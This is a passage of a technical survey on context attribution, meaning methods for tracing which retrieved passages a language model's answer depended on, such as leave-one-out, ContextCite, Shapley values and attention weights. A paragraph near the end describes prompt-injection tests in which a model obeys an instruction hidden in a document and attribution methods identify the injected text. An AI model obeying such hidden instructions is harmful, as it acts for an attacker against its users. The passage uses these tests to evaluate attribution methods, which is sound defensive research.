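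This situation is not rare, since documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap in content, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where leave-one-out gives an agent no credit if a clone can do its work. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example with passages and, instead of using leave-one-out, scores each passage by averaging its effect over many combinations of the others.

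Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), who present shortcuts for computing leave-one-out scores in *AttriBoT*, strongly recommend removing duplicates from the context first. This is easy for exact copies but harder for a passage like C, which comes from another publication and may say that the bridge "first carried traffic in 1932". An experimenter who recognises the overlap can delete A and C together, but finding such groups without already knowing which passages overlap takes many more passes through the model. A context of 94 sentences has 4,371 pairs, and if a fact is stated three times, removing any pair still leaves at least one statement of it.

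Sufficiency tests avoid the search, since testing each source alone takes only about as many forward passes as leave-one-out. But they fail on some sentences that leave-one-out handles. For example, no single passage is sufficient for "It was in use for 75 years", but deleting B should make that sentence much less probable. Running both tests covers more cases than either alone.

Now suppose the model labels the sentence "quoted from A". Deleting A and C together can confirm that the date depended on the context, but nothing in the table favours A over C. If the sentence copies A word for word and C phrases the fact differently, deleting A should make that exact wording less probable, even though C still contains the date. Such a drop would be evidence that the sentence was quoted from A. A condensed sentence shares little wording with either passage, so ablation may not be able to distinguish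 "condensed from A" from "condensed from C".

### Comparing whole distributions

The log-probability of a sentence uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Li and colleagues compare the model's whole prediction at each position instead. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence of the context at a time, so it is a form of leave-one-out. At each token of the answer, it takes the distribution over the entire vocabulary with the full context, P, and the one without the sentence, Q, and computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

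JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary of P · log(P/M). It measures how badly M predicts a token drawn from P. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, or one bit, when no token has nonzero probability under both. The deleted sentence's score is the sum of the Jensen-Shannon divergences over the tokens of the answer.

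Li and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because it is bounded. The Kullback-Leibler divergence directly between P and Q can become very large if, after the deletion, the model gives almost no probability to a token that it used before. They also tried total variation distance and two other measures, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best balance of accuracy and compute.

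But the divergence is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of the change. Suppose there are only two candidate years. Deleting one passage lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.6, while deleting another, which gives a rival date, raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. The divergence is 0.09 bits in both cases, but the log-probability scores are 0.41 and −0.41. Anyone using ARC-JSD to check a label should also look at the sign of the log-probability difference, which the same passes provide, because a passage that contradicts the sentence could otherwise be mistaken for its source.

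The main tests used four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and three question-answering datasets in which annotators had marked the sentences that contain the answer. Li and colleagues checked how often the sentence with the highest score was one the annotators had marked. On MuSiQue, where questions require combining facts from several passages, ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than ContextCite and two methods that trace contributions through the network's internals. None of these three methods is plain leave-one-out, so the comparison does not show how much the divergence itself contributed.

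The annotators, though, marked the sentences that support an answer, while ARC-JSD is meant to measure which sentences the model depended on. If a model answers from parametric memory, a perfect test of dependence would find no source, and this evaluation would count that as an error. The evaluation makes sense only to the extent that the models relied on the marked sentences. That is plausible for small models and obscure questions, but less so for large models and well-known facts.

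Li and colleagues also report that ARC-JSD is up to three times as fast as the alternatives, but the speedup depends on the length of the context. A MuSiQue context has 94 sentences on average, so ARC-JSD needs about 95 passes. ContextCite was run with either 256 ablations or 32. ARC-JSD takes well under half as many passes as the larger setting, but about three times as many as the smaller one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller setting takes less compute for long contexts, though it is less accurate.

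### When every score is low

Sometimes no source scores above the noise, which Li and colleagues take to mean that the model answered from parametric memory or that the passages were irrelevant. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the median noise, they suggest reporting that the model used no evidence passage. That seems better than naming the highest-scoring sentence. However, the score is a sum over tokens, so noise accumulates in long answers, and a fixed cut-off will miss some long answers that came from memory.

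A more serious problem is that redundancy produces the same pattern. In the bridge example, all three passages have identical distributions before and after deletion, so ARC-JSD would give each of them 0 bits and report that the model used no evidence. In fact the model had no other way of knowing the date. One extra pass, with the whole context removed, helps to separate the two cases:

| Leave-one-out scores | Whole context removed | Likely explanation |
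|---|---|---|
| One is high | Probability falls | The sentence depended on that passage |
| All near zero | Probability falls | Several passages state the fact |
| All near zero | Probability holds | The model can produce the sentence from memory |

Even the last row does not prove that the model ignored the passages, because knowledge in the weights can mask a passage's influence.

The second row is not certain either. A model trained to answer from documents may decline to answer without any passages, even if it learned the date in training, as Command R+ may have done when given only the Nixon speech. Replacing the context with irrelevant passages of the same length would be a useful control because the model would still have documents to answer from, but it might decline then too.

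### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Adding sentences to the context increases both the number of passes leave-one-out needs and the length of each pass, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the computation. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation with four shortcuts, which can be combined.

The simplest way to reduce the computation is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the twentieth sentence does not affect its internal results for the first nineteen. Storing and reusing those results saves about half the computation in theory and gave a 1.6-fold speed-up in practice. The scores are unchanged apart from rounding errors.

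The next shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, keep the few with the highest scores, and test individual sentences only within those. For a document of ten paragraphs with four sentences each, exact leave-one-out makes 40 passes over 39 sentences, or 1,560 sentence readings. Deleting the paragraphs one at a time takes ten passes over 36 sentences, and testing the sentences of the best two paragraphs takes eight passes over seven sentences. That is 416 readings, a little over a quarter as many. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several Wikipedia passages, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B.

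Using a smaller proxy model reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family computes how probable that answer is with and without each source. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88. Proxies from a different family did somewhat worse. The fourth shortcut, pruning, uses the proxy only to draw up a shortlist, which the large model then scores. When the 8-billion-parameter model shortlisted ten sources, the list included 85% of the sources that the large model scored unusually high.

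Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring an answer's sources took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by whether the approximate scores ranked the most influential sources first. At nearly every level of compute, their combinations of shortcuts ranked sources more accurately than attention weights, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite. On HotpotQA, they also compared the rankings with the sentences that human annotators had marked. With a 300-fold speed-up, agreement with the annotators was only 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out.

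Most of these results measure how closely the shortcuts match exact leave-one-out, and the shortcuts mostly share its failures. If A and C are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph alone has no effect, so the program may discard both before it tests any sentence. If it discards only C, A scores 4.0 in the next round. That counts as an error because exact leave-one-out gives A a score of 0, but 4.0 is the more useful answer.

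Proxies can mislead provenance checks because a small model may need the passage for a date that the large model has memorised. The small model's score would then show a dependence that the large model does not have. A correlation of 0.94 over many sentences does not rule out such cases. To check whether a label gives the right origin, it seems safer to use the proxy only to shortlist passages and to score those with the large model.

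### Estimating all the scores from fewer calls

Liu and colleagues support their shortcuts with experiments, which cannot guarantee the result on a new document. Liaw and colleagues prove a guarantee. Their algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out values, with an error proportional to ε, using on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls to the model, or n calls if that is fewer. It succeeds with a probability of 0.99, provided the model meets a condition called stability. The number of calls does not otherwise depend on the length of the context. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, before a constant factor, whether the context has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand.

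To define stability, Liaw and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and deleting a source with a dial. The weight wᵢ is 0 when source i is fully present and 1 when it is fully masked, and values in between mask it partly. The log-probability of the answer becomes a smooth function φ of all the weights, which can be expanded around the full context:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

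The coefficient aᵢ describes the immediate effect of starting to mask source i. For two different sources i and j, bᵢⱼ describes how the effect of masking one changes as the other is masked, and later terms involve three or more factors. Stability requires that if we square all the coefficients of degree r, add them up and take the square root, the result is at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive number B. Here α(B) may depend on B but should not grow with the length of the context. The theorem uses only B = 4, so the permitted size shrinks by a factor of four with each degree. The error is then at most ε · α(4).

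The leave-one-out value of source i is φ with wᵢ at 1 and every other weight at 0, so it equals φ(0) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + …, with no terms that mix different sources. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, gives every aᵢ at once with little more computation than one pass. The remaining terms are harder to compute. For degree two, the algorithm draws a random complex number gⱼ for each source and differentiates the gradient in that direction, which gives Σⱼ bᵢⱼgⱼ for every i at once. It then multiplies this sum by the complex conjugate of gᵢ and averages over several draws. The products that involve different sources average out to zero, leaving bᵢᵢ. Higher degrees work similarly.

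These averages are noisy for sources that interact strongly with others. The algorithm estimates the noise, deletes the noisiest sources one by one to get their exact values, and uses the averages for the rest. It also discards the most extreme draws before averaging.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They consider functions with only the quadratic terms Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ. The leave-one-out values are then the diagonal entries bᵢᵢ of a matrix, and each call reveals only the products of that matrix with one or two vectors. For some matrices, no procedure can recover the whole diagonal to within ε in fewer calls than the formula gives, up to a constant factor. The bound covers any algorithm that obtains function values, gradients and directional derivatives of the gradient from the model, even if it chooses each call after seeing the last result. It does not cover proxy models,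 which bring in information from elsewhere, and an algorithm may need fewer calls on contexts easier than the worst case.

The experiment is small, and Liaw and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer, blue, and deleting that item lowered the log-probability of the model's answer the most. They had already used the gradient to single out this item, so they computed its value exactly and applied the random method to the other eleven. Over 128 trials with eight draws each, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier method given the same number of draws. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, which is consistent with stability.

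With twelve items, deleting each one in turn may well be faster. The coefficients were measured with the seventh item always present, so the test provides little evidence about stability when the decisive passage is partly masked. The theorem's usefulness depends on whether stability holds for larger models and for long contexts full of related passages, which is still unknown. Each call also takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass and requires access to the model's weights.

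Redundancy makes the condition somewhat harder to meet. The simplest smooth function that fits the bridge example, written in logits, is φ = 4 − 8 · w_A · w_C. Its only interaction is large, and α(4) must be at least 91. To guarantee an error of at most one logit, ε must then be about 0.01. The algorithm would still work, but it would measure no change from deleting only A or only C.

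## Surrogate models fitted to many ablations

Leave-one-out never removes A and C together, so it misses a date that both give. An experimenter can instead remove many random groups of passages, record the sentence's probability each time, and fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the remaining passages. This formula is called a surrogate model, and its coefficients serve as attribution scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah, Georgiev and Madry describe a widely reused method of this kind in *ContextCite*.

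### How ContextCite computes its scores

ContextCite scores one sentence of a fixed answer in four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for every source and delete the sources that come up tails.
2. Compute the probability p of the original sentence with the remaining sources, and convert it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat the first two steps for a set number of ablations, such as 32.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results and take each source's coefficient as its score.

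With d sources, the formula is

logit p ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ is the predicted rise in the logit when source i is added, whatever else is in the context.

The linear formula predicts the logit of p because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A linear formula for p itself could predict 1.3. A logit can also be any number, and converting it back always gives a valid probability.

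For a long sentence, p is tiny, so 1 − p is almost 1 and the logit is nearly equal to the log-probability. Long sentences can therefore have much larger weights than short ones. In the randomly chosen examples from Cohen-Wang and colleagues for Llama-3-8B, the highest weight is 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary, 1.82 for an answer about a musician and 0.039 for an answer about a politician's party. The weights rank the sources of one sentence, but using the same cut-off for all sentences would make little sense. Turning ContextCite's weights into citations requires a further rule for choosing among the scored sources, and *SelfCite* (2025) describes a simple one.

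The fit uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. With n ablations, it minimises

(1/2n) · Σ (actual logit − predicted logit)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

and ContextCite sets λ to 0.01. Because the penalty depends on absolute values, LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters when there are fewer ablations than sources. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the team fitted the surrogate to 32 ablations. Infinitely many sets of 98 weights reproduce 32 measurements, and the penalty favours those in which few sources matter.

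That preference is reasonable if most sentences in an answer depend on few sources. The team checked this in two datasets by deleting sources one at a time. Even in long contexts, often only a few deletions changed a sentence's probability by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect. The logits under random ablations fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone.

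A known result about LASSO explains why so few ablations can be enough. If the true relationship is linear and only k of the d sources matter, the required number of ablations grows in proportion to k · log(d). For k = 2, this product is about 9 with 98 sources and 14 with 980, so ten times as many sources need only about 50% more ablations. Choosing which sources to include by coin toss helps because it makes each source's presence independent of the others.

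Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This is probably an overestimate, since scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass and each ablation removes about half the context. The same ablations can be reused for every sentence of the answer, so scoring a second sentence adds almost no compute.

### The bridge example again

In the bridge example, the logit of "The bridge opened in 1932" is 4 if A or C is present and −4 if both are removed. The best linear fit to all combinations gives A and C a weight of 4 each, B a weight of 0, and b = −2. The LASSO penalty would lower the weights of A and C only to 3.96.

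| Dated passages left | True logit | Predicted logit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| A alone | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| C alone | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | −4 | −2 | +2 |

The scores are much better than those of leave-one-out, which gave every passage 0, but the formula's predictions are poor. It gives the sentence a probability of 0.12 without A and C (the true figure is 0.02) and 0.88 with A alone (the true figure is 0.98). No other choice of weights would reduce the total squared error, because a linear formula cannot express "A or C".

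More copies also make the scores worse. Each passage that gives the date has a weight of 2 when there are three of them and 0.5 when there are five. With five, an ablation reveals the dependence only if it removes all of them, which happens once in 32 times on average. A run of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never removing all five, and then every weight is zero, as with leave-one-out. *ContextCite* lists repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggests checking the surrogate on a few ablations left out of the fit.

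### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a context, the method adds the sources one at a time, records how much each one raises the logit, and averages each source's increase over all possible orders. In the bridge example, whichever of A and C is added first raises the logit by 8 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 4.

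ContextCite's weights are averages as well. With unlimited ablations and no penalty, the weight of a source is its average effect over all subsets of the other sources, each subset counting equally. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. A Shapley value gives equal weight to each subset size instead, so the few subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full count for more. With two copies of the date the results are the same, but with more copies they separate:

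| Passages giving the date | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole context, here 8, so redundancy divides the credit among sources without reducing the total. This is an advantage when auditing a label on a well-documented fact. But exact values for 98 sources would require ablating about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, so in practice people estimate them from samples, and here too a sample can miss the decisive subsets.

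The methods also treat interactions differently. With a and c equal to 1 when A and C are present, the logit in the bridge example is

−4 + 8a + 8c − 8ac

and the last term is the interaction. Leave-one-out subtracts all of it from each source, giving 0. Testing each source alone ignores it, giving 8. Shapley values split it equally, giving 4. ContextCite's weights also come to 4, but its formula has no interaction term, so the interaction reappears as the prediction errors of 2. Shapley values need no assumption about how sources interact, since the rule for dividing the credit works for any interaction. They are no better as predictions. Starting from −4 and adding the values gives the right logit for the full context and the empty one, but 0 for A alone, which is off by 4.

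Neither set of scores shows the kind of interaction. A sentence that states an inference, for example, may need two passages together. If its logit were 4 with both present and −4 otherwise, each passage would again score 4, so an auditor who sees 4 and 4 can't tell whether either passage is enough or both are necessary. Adding a product term for each pair of sources would distinguish the two cases, but 98 sources would need 4,753 such terms.

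Kernel SHAP, an earlier method by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values with a regression much like ContextCite's, but gives the ablations unequal weights. For 98 sources, the subsets that keep a single source have about 25 times as much total weight as those that keep half. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that deleting ContextCite's top sources lowered the answer's probability more than deleting Kernel SHAP's, especially when there were few ablations. This result favours ContextCite for finding sources whose removal matters, but it does not show that Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values badly.

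### Two measures of accuracy

That comparison used the top-k log-probability drop. The experimenter deletes the k highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability falls:

drop(k) = ℓ(C) − ℓ(C without the top k sources)

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. When k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition finds the source with the largest single effect. In the bridge example, the drop for ContextCite's scores is 0 at k = 1 and 4.0 at k = 2, when both A and C are removed.

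The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the scores, not only the highest. The experimenter draws new random ablations and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists and is 1 when the order is the same.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can be high even when every prediction is wrong. Over all combinations of passages in the bridge example, ContextCite's weights have an LDS of 0.82, though each predicted logit is off by 2. *ContextCite* recommends the LDS for checking a surrogate on held-out ablations, but the average size of the errors would show redundancy more clearly.

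### Results on three datasets

The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The contexts in TyDi QA are whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences, and the news articles in CNN DailyMail, a summarisation dataset, average 32. Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini generated the answers, and the team scored the sources separately for each sentence of an answer. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and three other methods. One adds up the model's attention to each source. Another uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the sentence's probability is to small changes in the source's tokens. The third compares the meaning of the source and the sentence without using the model.

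With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both measures, and using more, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. For TyDi QA, 32 ablations are about a fifth of the passes that leave-one-out needs. For the average CNN DailyMail article, leave-one-out needs no more than 32 passes, so ContextCite's benefit there comes from removing sources in groups.

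Smaller tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B gave similar results. The LDS was lower when the team scored individual words on a reading-comprehension dataset. They suggest that a sentence may depend on many words at once, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do. Provenance labels that point to a phrase would probably have the same problem.

These results are from 2024, and the models were small even then, apart from Llama-3-70B. In later comparisons, run by the methods' own developers, ARC-JSD and the faster versions of leave-one-out generally outperformed ContextCite. Liaw and colleagues object that surrogates carry no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when sources interact nonlinearly. The k · log(d) result does offer a kind of guarantee, but only if the relationship is linear and sparse. Liaw and colleagues' own guarantee is also conditional and covers only leave-one-out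 values.

Researchers have continued to use the surrogate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adopts the same logits, LASSO and penalty. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations in which an AI agent takes many turns, using 64 ablations per call. It masks sources instead of deleting them, so that the remaining tokens keep their positions. Applying ContextCite recursively, to trace a result back through earlier turns, outperformed a single application on every measure and with every model.

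Recursion addresses a weakness that *ContextCite* illustrates with the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When an experimenter scores the second sentence, the first remains in the answer so far. The model can infer the age from it even without the source, so the source scores close to zero. An auditor would have to trace the age to the first sentence and then that sentence to the source. Each call in *Tokengeist* takes 64 forward passes, while the attention-based methods need one.

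### Using the top sources to verify an answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite could help a model detect its own mistakes. They reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that produced it do not support it. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The researchers ran ContextCite with 256 ablations on each answer and kept the highest-scoring sentences or, for HotpotQA, the whole documents that contained them. Llama-3-8B then merged each question and its answer into a single statement and, given only the selected text, answered yes or no to whether the statement followed from it. The probability it assigned to "yes" was the verification score.

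On both datasets, scores based on the selected sources separated correct answers from incorrect ones with a substantially higher AUROC than scores based on the entire context.

The design is attractive for provenance labels because ContextCite first finds the sources that the sentence depended on, and the model then checks whether they support it. ContextCite should pick out a misread passage, such as the one about the ferry, and the model should then find that it doesn't support the sentence.

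However, the gain may come simply from shortening the context, since the selected text is much shorter than the full context and models often do better with less irrelevant text. In a companion experiment, Llama-3-8B answered the questions more accurately when it received only the top sources for its first answer. The verification experiment did not compare the selected text with equally short selections made by ordinary search or similarity of meaning, so it cannot separate the benefit of knowing which sources caused the answer from the benefit of a shorter context.

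### A surrogate for models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a given sentence, which many commercial models do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that requires only prompts and responses. While ContextCite fits a new surrogate to each answer, this method trains a single surrogate on 20,000 prompts and the target model's responses to them. The surrogate then scores new answers without calling the target model.

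The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that assigns a number E(x, y) to a prompt x and a response y. Low energy means that the two go together. For each real pair, training minimises

−log [ h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′)) ], where h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/0.1)

and the sum runs over false pairs. Some false pairs combine the prompt with an answer written by a person or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, which teaches it what belongs with what.

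The energy model provides the training signal for a second network, the interpreter. The interpreter takes the prompt, the response and the chosen response sentence as input, and gives every prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Its training rewards low energy between the chosen sentence and the selected part of the prompt, and high energy between the chosen sentence and the rest. A penalty keeps the selection small. Every few rounds, the team may also send the selected sentences to the target model and train the energy model on the new response, but they found this step optional on standard benchmarks.

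Rezaee and colleagues compare their method's 20,000 initial calls with the 1,000 calls per prompt they allot to LIME, an older method that fits a linear surrogate to random deletions. At that rate, their method starts to save calls after 20 prompts. If 32 ablations per prompt were enough, it would start to save calls after 625 prompts.

The team used WikiBio to test whether the selected sentences mattered. In this task, the prompt lists facts about a person and the model turns them into a short biography. They ran the target model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. They used an entailment model to score how well each new text implied the original sentence, and called the difference between the two scores the "faithfulness gap". A second version uses the log-probability of the original sentence, which is available for these open models.

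| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | Gemma-2-9B, entailment | Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability | Gemma-2-9B, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Target model asked to explain itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to explain | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
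| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

The surrogate is clearly better than random selection, but LIME is ahead in every column. String matching, which looks for shared names and numbers, is far ahead on log-probability. Rezaee and colleagues write that their method beats the target models' own explanations. Under the entailment measure, which they call their gold standard, this is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own explanation had the largest gap in the column. Gemma's result is a rare point in favour of self-reports, but its advantage disappears under log-probability.

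The gap is a rough measure. It doesn't account for the number of sentences selected, so a method that selected the whole prompt would probably do very well. The entailment score also leaves out the "neutral" verdict, so a text that doesn't mention the fact still gets a score between contradiction and entailment. Without the selected sentences, Llama's biographies scored 0.51 on average, which could mean that half of them still included the fact or that many omitted it.

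The team did not measure a faithfulness gap for GPT-4o mini, the only closed model among the three target models. Instead, they measured how often the interpreter's top sentence received the highest or second-highest score from another language model, which was 64–75% of the time, depending on the other model. But the sample prompts in the paper have only about two to four sentences, and when there are two, either choice counts as correct. The team also tested the energy model on 500 response sentences, each paired with a prompt sentence that leads to it and a distractor on the same topic. The energy model ranked the right sentence above the distractor 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test items, so this result shows that the energy model is good at telling which sentences belong together, but not what GPT-4o mini relied on.

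The main risk with this kind of surrogate is that it can give a high score to a passage the model didn't use. The interpreter learns to explain the energy model, and the energy model learns which sentences tend to occur together in the target model's prompts and responses. If a model wrote "The bridge opened in 1932" from memory with passage A in the prompt, A would presumably still get a high score, because the two fit together perfectly. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. ContextCite can also misrepresent the model, as the bridge example shows, but it is fitted to how the model's output changes under real deletions for the sentence in question, and a few more deletions are enough to check it. For an audit of provenance labels, the energy-based surrogate looks more like a support check than a dependence test.

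### What a high score on ablation tests can show

The top-k drop and the LDS both judge an attribution method by how well it predicts the effect of removing sources. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller argue in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that this hides an important failure. If the model already knows a fact, a removal-based method gives a low score to the passage that states it, and a removal-based evaluation counts that score as correct, even though neither shows whether the model took the fact from the passage or from memory.

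Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about Sir Robert Askin and asked which party he represented. It answered "the Liberal Party of Australia". The top source had a weight of 0.039, so adding it multiplies the predicted odds of the sentence by only 1.04. Llama-3-8B may have known the answer from training, or the article may mention his party so often that no random ablation removed every mention. The weights look the same either way. They could also have a high LDS, since the LDS depends on the order of the effects and not on their size.

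If an attribution score is meant to measure dependence, new ablations are a legitimate test of its accuracy. *ContextCite* accepts that a supporting source can score low when the model can state the fact without it, and calls this behaviour unintuitive rather than wrong. The evaluation becomes circular when someone treats a high LDS as evidence that the method finds where facts came from.

Prompt injection allows an independent test because the cause of the response is known in advance. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and when the model obeys it, the instruction is almost certainly the cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. Their detailed results are more mixed: 90% for 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% for 22 computer-generated ones, and 90 out of 91 for attacks on Llama-3-8B. One of the misses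 may not be an error. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire, a subject the model refused to discuss even without the attack.

These results are good evidence that ContextCite can find a strong, unique cause. An injected instruction is neither repeated elsewhere in the context nor stored in the model's memory, so the test does not cover the two conditions that cause problems for provenance labels.

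Trinh and colleagues created the second condition by fine-tuning models on documents that later appeared in the context. They compared each method's ranking of sources before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap was 0.42 for ContextCite, 0.43 for TokenShapley, which uses Shapley-style values, and 0.36 for both AttriBoT and TracLLM, two methods related to leave-one-out. The team regards low overlap as a fault because, in their view, a passage contributes to the answer whether or not the model has also learned the fact. On the definition of dependence this is wrong, because a passage's score should fall if fine-tuning means that the model can answer without it.

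They also measured what share of the context's benefit the top sources preserved on their own, and what share was lost without them. This is also a removal test, but it uses answer accuracy instead of log-probability. With three sources selected, the geometric mean of the two shares for Llama-3-8B was 0.56 for ContextCite, 0.53 for TracLLM, 0.43 for AttriBoT and 0.13 for TokenShapley. With one source, TracLLM had the highest mean, 0.61, and ContextCite had 0.38. Nearly all the underlying shares for the three ablation methods are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they rest on small differences in accuracy, so the order of the leading methods means little.

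In the part of the study closest to provenance labels, the team tested whether the methods could sort passages by origin. Each question came with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. The team used each method's scores to guess which passages the model already had in its weights, and concluded that none of the four methods could tell them apart. The reference labels are imperfect, since a model may not remember every document it was fine-tuned on and may know facts in the others from its original training. A more basic flaw is that the rules for turning scores into guesses assume the model already knows what a relevant passage says if removing it has little effect. Removing it could also have little effect because another passage contains the same facts.

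## Attention, gradients and other signals from inside the model

Ablation methods must rerun the model, often dozens of times for a single answer. But while a model writes a sentence, it already computes attention weights, which control how it combines earlier tokens. If these weights showed which passages mattered, one run might be enough. Researchers tried them before other internal signals.

### What an attention weight measures

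Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector for every token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

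Each head computes a query vector q for the current token i, and a key vector k and a value vector v for every token j that it can read. The attention weight from i to j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √m)

where m is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can read. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

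The experiments in *ContextCite* score a passage by adding up these weights over the passage's tokens and averaging over all heads and layers. When the score is for a whole generated sentence, it is also averaged over that sentence's tokens. Adding up the weights favors long passages over short ones.

A token with a large attention weight may still have little influence, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on "1932", whose value vector has length 2. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.07, and the year contributes one of length 0.4. Later layers may also cancel a token's contribution or make no use of it.

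Attention can also point to the wrong passage. After the first layer, a token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so a head that attends to the first words of passage B may be picking up information from passage A. Averaging over heads can hide the one that matters. If a single head puts a weight of 0.9 on "1932" and the other 1,023 put none on it, the average is about 0.0009.

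### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had used attention weights to explain predictions for several years when Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which classified texts or answered questions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention.

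Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". When they moved the attention to "was" and kept everything else fixed, the prediction hardly changed. They concluded that the original weights could not be the reason for the prediction.

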